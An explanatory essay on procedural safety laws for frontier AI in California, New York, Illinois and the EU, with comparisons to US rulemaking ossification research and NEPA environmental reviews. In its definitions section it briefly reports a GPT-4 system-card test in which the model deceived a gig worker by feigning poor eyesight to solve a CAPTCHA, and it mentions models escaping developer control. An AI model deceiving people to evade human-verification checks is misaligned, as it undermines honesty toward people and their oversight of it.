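# Could procedural safety requirements for frontier AI ossify into box-checking?

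## What must frontier AI companies write down, and how could that go wrong?

Frontier AI regulation applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. California passed the first American statute of this kind in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. Comparable duties have applied in the European Union since August 2025. These laws target severe and unusual harms, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes its developer's control. They rely mainly on documents, requiring a company to plan how it will handle such risks, assess its models, publish some of the results and report serious incidents. Supporters see this as a way to learn about a poorly understood technology without halting its development. Skeptics expect the rules to fall behind the technology, or the paperwork to change nothing inside the company.

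### The documents

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time, such as the largest models behind ChatGPT or Claude. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and they usually base it on the amount of computation used to train the model.

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties stronger security and release safeguards to tests of what a model can do. A typical commitment might be that if testing shows a model gives a novice real help in making a chemical weapon, the company will hold the model back until certain safeguards work.

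A system card describes a single model's tests, abilities, risks and safeguards, and the developer publishes it when it releases the model. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 describes a test in which the model got a gig worker to solve a "prove you are human" puzzle by pretending to have poor eyesight.

A risk report covers everything a company is currently running. A developer might report, for instance, that its current models can write working attack software and that its staff let them run experiments unattended. It would then explain why it still considers serious harm unlikely, perhaps because it logs and reviews what the models do.

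A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from other industries. Operators of British offshore oil platforms, for example, must submit one to their regulator. An AI safety case might claim that a certain model, with certain safeguards, will not materially help anyone make a biological weapon. Smaller claims would support this one, such as that the model lacks a key piece of know-how or that a filter catches most dangerous requests, and each would rest on test results. A system card can list results and leave readers to judge them, but a company writing a safety case has to reach a conclusion and defend it. None of the three state laws requires a safety case.

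### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

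Most duties fall on large developers. Smaller ones must still publish a basic report with each model, report serious incidents and refrain from misleading statements. But the act's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that ignores these duties faces no fine under it.

The central duty, set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is for a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the statute's name for a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and its handling of risks from models that it uses only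 in-house. The framework addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's evasion of control. A company must review its framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

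A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Seven of the required items are simple: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

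Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A company may choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders will not see them.

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The term is defined to include loss of control of a model causing death or injury. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

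SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Employees who work on these risks are protected from retaliation if they report a danger or a violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, the maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

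### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law on December 19, 2025. The governor signed a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The rewrite brought it close to California's law. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) has the same thresholds and ten subjects, but it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. California's text omits "in detail" and uses the looser verb "approaches". New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and consider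 further reporting duties.

Illinois enacted its version in mid-2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts a year later, as does the act's main novelty, a yearly independent audit. Auditors will have access to unredacted documents, neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. They will determine whether the company has substantially complied with the act's documentation duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, but not whether its models are safe enough. The transparency report is required from January 2027, so large developers must summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not require until 2028, though in practice California's law already requires one.

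The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to general-purpose models more broadly and adds duties for those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from a year later. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission published a more detailed code of practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter commits them to writing a safety framework,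 and a report on each model before it goes on the market.

| | In force in December 2026? | Time to report an incident | Largest penalty | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York | No; starts January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Legislature; a state office can add regulations |
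| Illinois | No; starts January 2027, with framework and audit in 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |
| European Union | Yes; duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Without undue delay; the code sets deadlines by severity | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU lawmakers; the Commission can adjust the computing threshold |

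In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state acts as a de facto national compliance standard because developers sell the same models nationwide. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the federal government tried to push back with a December 2025 executive order that threatened states with the loss of federal funds. Several states narrowed their AI laws as a result, but the order did not stop these three acts.

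### Binding a company to its own plan

A procedural requirement is a duty to carry out and record a process, while a substantive standard is a duty to reach a stated result or use a stated safeguard. In a restaurant kitchen, "keep the refrigerator below 5°C" is substantive, and "write a food-safety plan, follow it and log your checks" is procedural.

SB 53 mostly resembles the food-safety plan. It does not cap the risk a model may pose, prescribe a test or give the state power to stop a release. Its bans on false statements and retaliation are substantive, but they regulate people's conduct at the company, not the model. The firmest safety obligation is for the company to follow a plan it wrote itself, an approach that regulation scholars call management-based.

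Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One promises in its framework to withhold any model that gives novices meaningful help with a chemical weapon. The other sets the same threshold but promises that, once a model crosses it, senior staff will review the evidence and choose suitable safeguards. Both frameworks probably cover the ten subjects. If both companies then release a model that crosses the threshold, with the same weak safeguards, the first has broken the law, while the second has complied as long as its senior staff held the review.

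California had earlier considered a firmer bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to build a shutdown capability into their models. Critics objected to this substantive safeguard and to the new liability the bill created. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, described SB 53 as the lighter successor, with requirements that companies can fill in as best practices emerge. The EU's AI Act comes closer to a substantive standard because it requires companies to mitigate systemic risk and lets the Commission demand safeguards or a recall, but it sets no level of acceptable risk.

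SB 53 penalizes missing or deficient documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework, but not carelessness as such. *What is California's AI safety law*, an explainer from the Brookings Institution, treats the law's definition of catastrophic risk as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. The text gives that reading little support, although legislators did write in their statement of intent that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. The explainer is more persuasive when it observes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. Even that has some value, since a company can no longer quietly drop a published promise.

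### Two ways to fail

Ossification happens when rules are so slow or hard to change that they fall behind what they govern. Suppose a 2027 state rule requires every developer to run a fixed set of 300 chemistry questions before release and file the score. By 2028 every new model gets nearly all of them right, so the score no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The agency drafts a better test, but hearings, objections and a lawsuit delay it until 2031. Companies keep filing near-perfect scores on the old test until then.

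Box-checking means formally meeting a requirement without affecting the risk behind it. Suppose a company's framework calls for a risk assessment before each release, and the safety staff write a careful one. The executives, who fixed the launch date a month earlier, never read it and would have released the same model with the same safeguards without the assessment. The company has still met its deadline and lied to nobody. Box-checking often takes the form of defensive paperwork, written mainly to protect its authors, for example by cutting any doubt that a plaintiff's lawyer could later quote.

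Ossification and box-checking need separate evidence, because a rule that an agency revises every year may still produce files that nobody opens, and people may do real work under a rule that is thirty years old.

The safety plans that companies write under SB 53 are fairly well protected against ossification, because a company can revise its plan whenever it likes. The law's scope is more vulnerable, because both thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million, are in the statute itself. Critics of SB 1047 had warned that a computing threshold could miss smaller models that reach worrying abilities through more efficient training, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (July 2025). Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that a definition can be too wide, burdening fairly benign models, or too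 narrow, letting risky models through. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

The act offers less protection against box-checking. The Attorney General can punish a company for breaking its plan, but the act contains no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation raised this objection in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), noting that enforcement is left to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

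Specifying which tests, thresholds and evidence companies must include would help prevent empty documents, but each requirement can become outdated. Had the state dictated the contents of those forty pages, it would have written the dangers of one particular year into law, much as it did with the chemistry questions. General rules that let companies choose their own methods are less likely to become outdated, but they also let a company choose an easy test. Heavier fines don't solve the problem either, because when the offense is breaking its own plan, a company has more reason to keep its promises but also more reason to make them vague.

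Much of the disagreement over these laws is about whether people fear outdated rules more than empty paperwork. John Bailey, comparing the three states in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandated transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. His argument addresses ossification, but it doesn't ensure that the documents will be worth reading, since a rule that specifies almost nothing can produce empty documents from its first day. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, are as concerned about the speed of AI and warn that hasty action can entrench ineffective policies. They propose letting companies design their own practices while government bodies check the companies' claims.

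Checking of that kind eases the conflict because an outsider with access to a company's records can check whether anyone used an assessment, even if the law doesn't prescribe its contents. Letting an agency revise a definition also eases it. SB 53 once had versions of both. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers responded to opponents' concerns by removing a requirement for independent audits from 2030. They also substituted the yearly recommendations for the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Other laws have since included some of these measures. New York's new office can write rules, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. CIO Dive reported that California passed two laws on outside assessors and auditors in September 2026. No state yet has both compulsory audits and an agency that can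 revise the definition of a frontier model.

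## Did procedure slow American rulemaking?

Letting an agency revise the definition of a frontier model helps only if the agency can finish before the new definition is also out of date. Since about 1990, lawyers and political scientists have argued over whether American federal agencies still write rules at a reasonable pace. Many law professors believe that courts, presidents and Congress have imposed so many requirements on rulemaking that agencies issue rules late or abandon them. Researchers who count rules have mostly found otherwise.

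### How an agency makes a rule

Congress often writes laws in general terms and leaves an agency to fill in the details with rules, which bind people much as a statute does. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the usual process for making these rules, known as notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from the public, considers them, and publishes a final rule with a short statement of its reasons. People affected by the rule can then challenge it in court, and judges can set it aside if they find it "arbitrary and capricious". Thomas McGarity, a law professor, praised this basic process in Senate testimony because affected people can take part directly and the agency has to explain itself.

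Early admirers of notice and comment saw it as a fast alternative to formal hearings with witnesses and cross-examination. Yackee and Yackee, in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), recount how the Food and Drug Administration used a formal hearing to decide what share of peanut butter must be peanuts. The agency began in 1959 and proposed 95 percent, then 90. The hearing produced nearly 8,000 pages of transcript, and an appeals court upheld the rule in 1970. Procedure caused only part of the delay, because officials also thought the question unimportant and gave it low priority.

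From about 1970, federal appeals judges also began to require agencies using notice and comment to show that they had taken a "hard look" at the issues. This meant giving a detailed explanation, discussing alternatives and offering strong reasons for any departure from past decisions. Otherwise, the judges could cancel the rule or send it back to the agency (a remand). The Supreme Court endorsed a version of this approach in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had withdrawn a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, and the Court held that the auto safety agency had not justified the withdrawal, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. Hard look review therefore makes new rules more laborious to produce, but it also protects existing rules against hasty repeal.

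Presidents and Congress also added steps to rulemaking. In 1981, Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to send their rules to the White House budget office, with a cost-benefit analysis for the major ones. Bill Clinton's later order limited this review to "significant" rules (Congressional Research Service, 2005). Congress required separate analyses of a rule's effects on small businesses and of the paperwork it would create, and an environmental impact statement for some federal actions. In 1993, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on procedure, supported White House review but warned that screening nearly every rule could unduly slow the whole system.

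### Why extra work might mean fewer rules

At a 1990 conference, E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), called the slowing of rulemaking "ossification". *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (McGarity 1992) is the classic statement of the problem. McGarity argued that rulemaking had become "increasingly rigid and burdensome" over the previous fifteen years, and that as a result agencies failed to regulate, regulated late, abandoned proposals or turned to improper methods.

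The mechanism starts with uncertainty about the courts. An agency drafting a limit on a factory solvent, for example, may expect manufacturers to sue but can't tell which of several hundred technical points a judge will find poorly supported. So its staff commission more studies and answer every objection they can think of. They do much of this before the public sees a proposal, because judges may also reject a final rule that differs too much from the proposed one. Richard Pierce, another law professor, reasoned in 1995 that an agency expecting five to ten years of work and an even chance of losing in court would seldom start.

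Once the solvent limit is in force, the same fear discourages the agency from revising it. A change needs a new round of notice and comment, and the agency must also explain why it has changed its mind. It may instead issue guidance, a document that explains how officials read the law or intend to use their powers. Guidance needs no public comment and in theory binds nobody, though a company that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator may treat it as binding. McGarity worried that agencies were already moving toward such tools, which give the public less say.

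### From safety standards to recalls

Supporters of the thesis most often cite the example of auto safety. Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor, and the lawyer David Harfst published a book about it in 1990. Their 2017 paper, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, follows the story through the auto safety agency's first fifty years.

Congress set up the program in 1966 to write safety standards for new cars, including standards that would force manufacturers to develop equipment they would otherwise have ignored. The power to make manufacturers recall defective cars was almost an afterthought. The agency in charge, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lost six of its ten court cases with the industry over its rules in its first decade. In one, brought by Chrysler and decided in 1972, the judges sent back a requirement for airbags or similar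 devices because the agency had not described the crash-test dummies precisely enough. Judges also asked for real-world proof that new equipment would work, which was hard to supply when hardly any cars had the equipment.

Courts were more lenient with recalls, upholding them without evidence that anyone had been hurt if NHTSA could show more than a handful of failures in a safety-related part. According to Mashaw and Harfst, the agency responded by focusing on recalls, and by the mid-1980s it had mostly stopped writing rules. Recalled vehicles rose from about 15 million in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80. This shift was probably bad for safety. A federal survey of crashes in 2008 traced about 95 percent to driver error or road conditions and only 2.4 percent to vehicle failure. Recalls only fix vehicle defects, while a rule requiring airbags can save people hit by a drunk driver.

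Cary Coglianese, who directs a program on regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, disputed most of this before a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, 2013). He argued that if the 1972 defeats had frightened the agency, its output should have dropped in 1973. Instead it issued an average of 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than in the four years before the defeats. It also repaired the Chrysler rule, with new dummy specifications, in about nine months. Output did fall later, to 19 rules a year in 1977–86, but the sharp drop in new proposals came after October 1974, when Congress, after many complaints from drivers, overrode the agency's ignition interlock standard. That standard had led to cars that would not start until people fastened their seat belts.

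Coglianese found the recall figures misleading too, because they include recalls that manufacturers began themselves. NHTSA-initiated defect recalls fell just after the 1972 defeats. The slowdown also has simpler explanations. A new agency writes many rules while it works through every part of the car for the first time, and then public enthusiasm and the budget shrink.

Both sides draw on the same 2004 NHTSA cost study. Mashaw and Harfst quote its finding that safety standards added little cost or weight to cars between 1974 and 1986, because no major new standard took effect. Coglianese cites its estimate that the standards cost an average of $268 per car in 1968–78 and $760 in 1991–2001, after adjusting for inflation. Both findings can be true, since NHTSA's rule-writing could slow for a dozen years and then pick up again.

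NHTSA began writing more rules around 2000 under pressure from Congress, but this recovery is weak evidence against the ossification thesis. Mashaw and Harfst found that the new rules largely required manufacturers to install equipment that many were already installing, such as electronic stability control. Companies had little reason to sue over such rules. Coglianese's count of court cases, in which judges fully upheld 61 percent of the challenged rules, is therefore a poor guide to how a more demanding rule would fare.

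Coglianese is more persuasive about the timing. Congress and angry motorists probably did at least as much as judges to end the early burst of rules. Mashaw and Harfst are more persuasive about what changed, because counting rules gives the same weight to a rule that forces a new device onto the market as to one that ratifies an existing device. In their later account, which is broader than the one Coglianese attacked, they describe an agency that adapted to pressure from all three branches of government, and they say that ossification is "rarely, if ever" fatal to regulation.

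### Counting rules

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee ran the broadest tests in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), using data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. They tested whether rules subject to extra procedures, such as White House review, took longer than other rules to get from proposal to final version, after adjusting for differences in deadlines and department budgets.

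Most rules were finished well within two years. According to *In Search of Slowness*, Coglianese's essay in The Regulatory Review on the Yackees' study, the analysis covered 14,495 rules, and those that went through White House review were finished sooner. Review was associated with further delay only among the minority of rules that had already been stuck for a long time. These results don't show that review speeds up rulemaking. The Yackees suspected that agencies pay more attention to rules that the White House will see, and important rules may move faster for reasons that statistical controls don't capture.

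Other studies had reached similar results. Anne Joseph O'Connell examined federal rulemaking from 1983 to 2003 and found that nine of the ten agencies she studied in detail took less than two years on average to finish a rule. William Jordan followed 61 rules that the federal appeals court in Washington sent back between 1985 and 1995. Agencies usually recovered by explaining their decisions better, and they failed to save any part of what they had wanted in only five cases. Jordan's finding weakens the claim that agencies are right to fear the courts, though they may fear them anyway.

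These studies all begin after the supposed slowdown of the 1970s, so they can't compare rulemaking before and after it. To make that comparison, Yackee and Yackee went back to 1950 and spent more than a year matching proposals to final rules at one department, Interior. They chose it because its main agencies had existed throughout the period and dealt with a wide range of subjects, from mining to endangered species. They ended up with 2,718 final rules.

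| Interior Department rules | Before 1976 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rules per year (from 1955) | 72 | 111 |
| Final rules per year (from 1955) | 62 | 94 |
| Proposals that became final | 89% | 88% |
| Final within 200 days of proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final within a year of proposal | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

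The Interior Department issued 50% more rules in the later period and did not abandon more of its proposals. Only 17 rules in the collection took five years or longer. The Yackees also did not find the department turning to press releases, internal orders or rules without public comment instead. Interior officials told them in 2010 that guidance was a poor substitute, since courts deferred more to rules that had been through public comment. The Supreme Court ended the main form of that deference in 2024, so agencies may now have less incentive to choose such rules over guidance.

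Nearly nine-tenths of the increase in output came from one agency, the Fish and Wildlife Service, which had to carry out the Endangered Species Act of 1973. Output elsewhere in the department rose by only about 9 percent. From 1974 to 1990 the service finished fewer than 60 percent of its endangered species rules within a year of proposing them, compared with almost all its other rules. Endangered species rules often rest on disputed science and provoke local opposition. Contested technical rules therefore took longer even in the study that did most to discredit the ossification thesis.

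Some of the added time went into better explanations. In 1959 the Park Service answered public comments on a rule with only a stock sentence saying it had considered "all relevant matters". Its 1986 rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, came with nearly 6,000 words on the comments and about as many on the rule's history and reasons. The Yackees consider this at least partly an improvement. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley is more skeptical of the usual defense of such procedures, that agencies with so much power need them to be legitimate.

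### What the counts leave out

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied to the Interior study in the same issue of the law review. Pierce admired the data but thought they tested the wrong claim, and admitted that supporters of the ossification thesis, Pierce included, had described it too broadly. Pierce argued that agencies issue most rules without much trouble because they are uncontroversial, and that ossification affects the small number with high stakes, roughly the hundred a year that the White House calls economically significant. In a 2014 summary of the reply, Pierce explained that these are rules with an annual effect on the economy of at least $100 million.

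Pierce also objected that the Yackees began measuring too late. An agency may work on a proposal for years before publishing it, and the Yackees acknowledged that they could measure only what came afterward. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters measured both stages for ninety EPA rules, with most of their evidence coming from limits on toxic air pollution. The EPA took about four years to prepare a proposal and another year and a half to make it final. Pierce applied that ratio to the Interior Department and concluded that most of its rules took six to eight years in all. That inference is weak, because many of the department's rules dealt with hunting, grazing or camping, which need far less preparation than limits on industrial chemicals. But for the technical rules at the center of the dispute, the EPA figures are the better guide.

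Wagner and colleagues also found that the EPA kept changing a high proportion of the rules for years after they were final, in response to petitions and lawsuits. Pierce counted this as further delay. It also casts doubt on the idea that agencies are afraid to change a finished rule. But a change forced by a litigant is different from one that officials make because the science has changed, and a company that benefits from an outdated rule has no reason to petition against it.

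A harder problem is deciding how long a rule should take. Over dinner, McGarity told the Yackees that comparing the present with the past missed the point, because critics were complaining that rulemaking is worse than it should be. Pierce proposed using the deadlines that Congress sets. According to a 1985 study, the EPA had met only 17 percent of 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act. That figure doesn't show how much of the delay came from procedure, and Congress sometimes sets deadlines that no agency could meet. Pierce also pointed to the federal board that cut steamboat explosions by 80 percent within five years of an 1852 law, with almost no required procedure and no judicial review. But he compares that success with one of the most notorious modern failures, the nearly twenty years that NHTSA needed to deal with a single hazard.

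Oddly, Pierce overlooked some of the best evidence that procedure slowed rulemaking. In his reply, he called the change in speed at the Interior Department relatively small, although the share of rules finished within 200 days had fallen by half.

Neither side had a good study of economically significant rules, which matter most to the dispute. Pierce conceded that work on them consisted mainly of case studies of one or a few rules at a time. The Yackees noted that in their earlier, government-wide data such rules were no more likely than others to be delayed, but that comparison also measured delay only from the published proposal.

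None of these datasets include rules that agencies never attempted. If EPA officials decide that a limit on some chemical would take eight years and lead to a lawsuit, and work on something easier, nothing appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices. The Yackees acknowledged that they could not test for this effect. The thesis predicts it more directly than any other, and it could be large or negligible.

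The evidence therefore doesn't support the general claim that procedure brought rulemaking to a halt. Ordinary rules did become slower between the 1950s and the 1980s, in most cases by months, but agencies kept producing them. The EPA figures and the case studies give decent support to the narrower claim that major and contested technical rules take many years. It is uncertain how much of that delay judges caused, given Jordan's findings and the other changes in the same period. Some of the delay comes from inside the agencies. Interior officials complained to the Yackees that their own lawyers' office was a "black hole" where draft rules could vanish for months or years.

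### Where this applies to AI

The history of federal rulemaking is a poor guide to the safety frameworks companies write under SB 53, because the companies face almost none of this procedure. A company need not publish a draft, answer comments or send anything to the White House, and no judge sends a framework back because its reasoning is thin. The threat of a lawsuit makes an agency build up its reasons, because a court will ask for them, but under SB 53 it gives a company a reason to keep its promises vague.

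The evidence of delay is more relevant to public bodies that might regulate companies. A rule requiring a particular test for dangerous abilities would be technical, expensive to satisfy and of great interest to some of the world's richest companies, and long delays are best documented for rules of this kind. New York's new office will follow state procedures, not federal ones, and the evidence about states is thinner. Stuart Shapiro compared states with different procedural hurdles in 2002 and found that party politics explained the pace of their rulemaking better than the hurdles did.

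The auto safety case points to another possibility, in which rules are issued on time but require little. NHTSA got past its opponents by requiring what manufacturers were already doing, and Mashaw and Harfst judge the resulting safety gains modest and perhaps illusory. SB 53 began similarly, since much of it turns the leading developers' existing promises into law. An AI regulator that wanted to avoid lawsuits could keep updating its rules this way for years, each time adopting whatever most of the companies had already agreed to do, and it would look busy to anyone counting its rules.

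## Does a mandatory analysis change the decision it precedes?

SB 53 makes large developers publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, but it leaves the decision to release with the company. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has similarly required US federal agencies to study the harm a major project may do to the environment before they build, fund or permit it. Researchers know a good deal about how this duty has shaped the agencies' studies, but less about how far it has shaped the projects.

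### The duty to look first

In the 1960s the US government backed large infrastructure and energy projects with little public input, often at the expense of people with little political power. Conversable Economist's *Re-interpreting US Law for Environmental Permitting* (2025), a blog post on the work of the law professor Zachary Liscow, describes the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) as a response to such cases. NEPA requires "a detailed statement" on any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment, including private projects that need a federal permit, such as a wind farm whose builder has to fill in a wetland.

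The agency first announces that it will prepare an environmental impact statement. It publishes a draft comparing the project with alternatives, takes public comments and answers them in a final version. Traditionally it then had to wait at least 30 days before deciding. Most projects never go through this process, because agencies can exempt routine kinds of action or write a shorter environmental assessment. *NEPA by the Numbers*, a report by Zapatka and Landau (2026) for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, found that agencies had exempted 91 percent of about 32,000 energy-related actions from further review.

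In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that NEPA requires an agency to discuss how it could reduce environmental harm, but not to reduce it. The Forest Service had issued a permit for a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State after a study predicted harm to the valley's air and mule deer. An appeals court ruled that NEPA obliged the agency to reduce the harm, and the Supreme Court reversed. Under NEPA, the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected the valley to lose all its deer, provided it had studied the loss first.

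The Court still expected the duty to matter. The required procedures, it wrote, were "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision".

### How lawsuits lengthen the documents

Opponents of a project can challenge the agency's decision in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act. They can't win under NEPA by showing that the project is a bad idea, so they argue that the environmental impact statement is incomplete. Wedeking (2025), a critic of these suits writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, lists typical complaints: the agency should have given numbers instead of describing an effect in words, used newer data, or considered one more alternative.

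A judge may send a statement back for omitting a topic, but hardly ever for being too long. Suppose an official reviewing a billion-dollar power line doubts that it will harm bats. Another forty pages on bats are a small burden compared with losing a year in court, so the official adds them. Bagley (2026), in *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, observes that a duty to "consider" something has no clear stopping point, and concludes that most of the cost of federal permitting comes from what agencies and developers do to protect themselves in court.

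The latest official figures on length are in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020). The Council, a White House office, counted the pages of 656 final statements and found an average of 661 and a median of 447, with appendices adding another 1,042 pages on average. Its regulations said that the main text should normally be under 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects. Only 7 percent of the statements were 150 pages or shorter. That comparison is a little unfair because the count included contents pages and similar material, but when the Council counted only the main text of the 2018 statements, just 19 percent met the target.

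The Council listed possible lawsuits as one influence on length but did not measure their effect. Some of the length has other causes, since final statements often reproduce the public's comments with the agency's replies, and one statement may have to serve several agencies. Whatever the cause, a manager given 1,700 pages will probably read only the summary.

### Page limits, deadlines and new instructions to judges

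In 2023 Congress made the page targets law, still exempting appendices, and gave agencies two years to finish an impact statement and one year to finish an assessment. Zapatka and Landau compared energy-related statements from before and after the change, counting every 500 words of main text as a page. The average fell from 317 pages to 269 and the median from 260 to 212, though 35 percent of the later statements exceeded 300 pages. They didn't measure appendices, so agencies may have moved some material there.

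Agencies have also become faster at completing environmental impact statements. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements, timed from the first announcement to the final version.

| Year of final statement | Median time | Finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
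| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

Most of the improvement came before the 2023 law set deadlines, and agencies had already begun many of the 2024 statements by then. The Council on Environmental Quality therefore considered it too early to judge the deadlines. In June 2025, the Council told Congress that agencies had reported missing the deadline for 153 assessments and two impact statements (Council on Environmental Quality, 2025). But reporting to the Council was voluntary, and the first statements begun after the law passed had only just reached their two-year deadline.

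Critics of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) tend to cite average review times, which a few very slow reviews push up. *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (Liscow, 2025) gives an average of more than four years. In data from the Council on Environmental Quality, agencies finished 118 environmental impact statements within a year, and 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

All three branches of government loosened NEPA in 2025. President Trump ordered the Council on Environmental Quality in January to propose repealing its NEPA regulations, and the Council issued the repeal in February, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the repeal final in January 2026, so each agency now relies on its own procedures. Congress also amended the statute again to let developers pay for a faster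 review.

In May 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, had written an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages before approving an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court threw out the approval, partly because the Board had said too little about the extra drilling the line would encourage and the refineries that would process the oil. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the justices reversed that ruling 8–0. They told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study, and not to require analysis of projects separate in time and place from the one under review.

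Even when an environmental impact statement falls short, a judge need not cancel the approval. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* quotes the Court's description of NEPA as a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* points out that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a NEPA challenger. The pressure for longer documents came from lower courts, and the new ruling is aimed at those courts.

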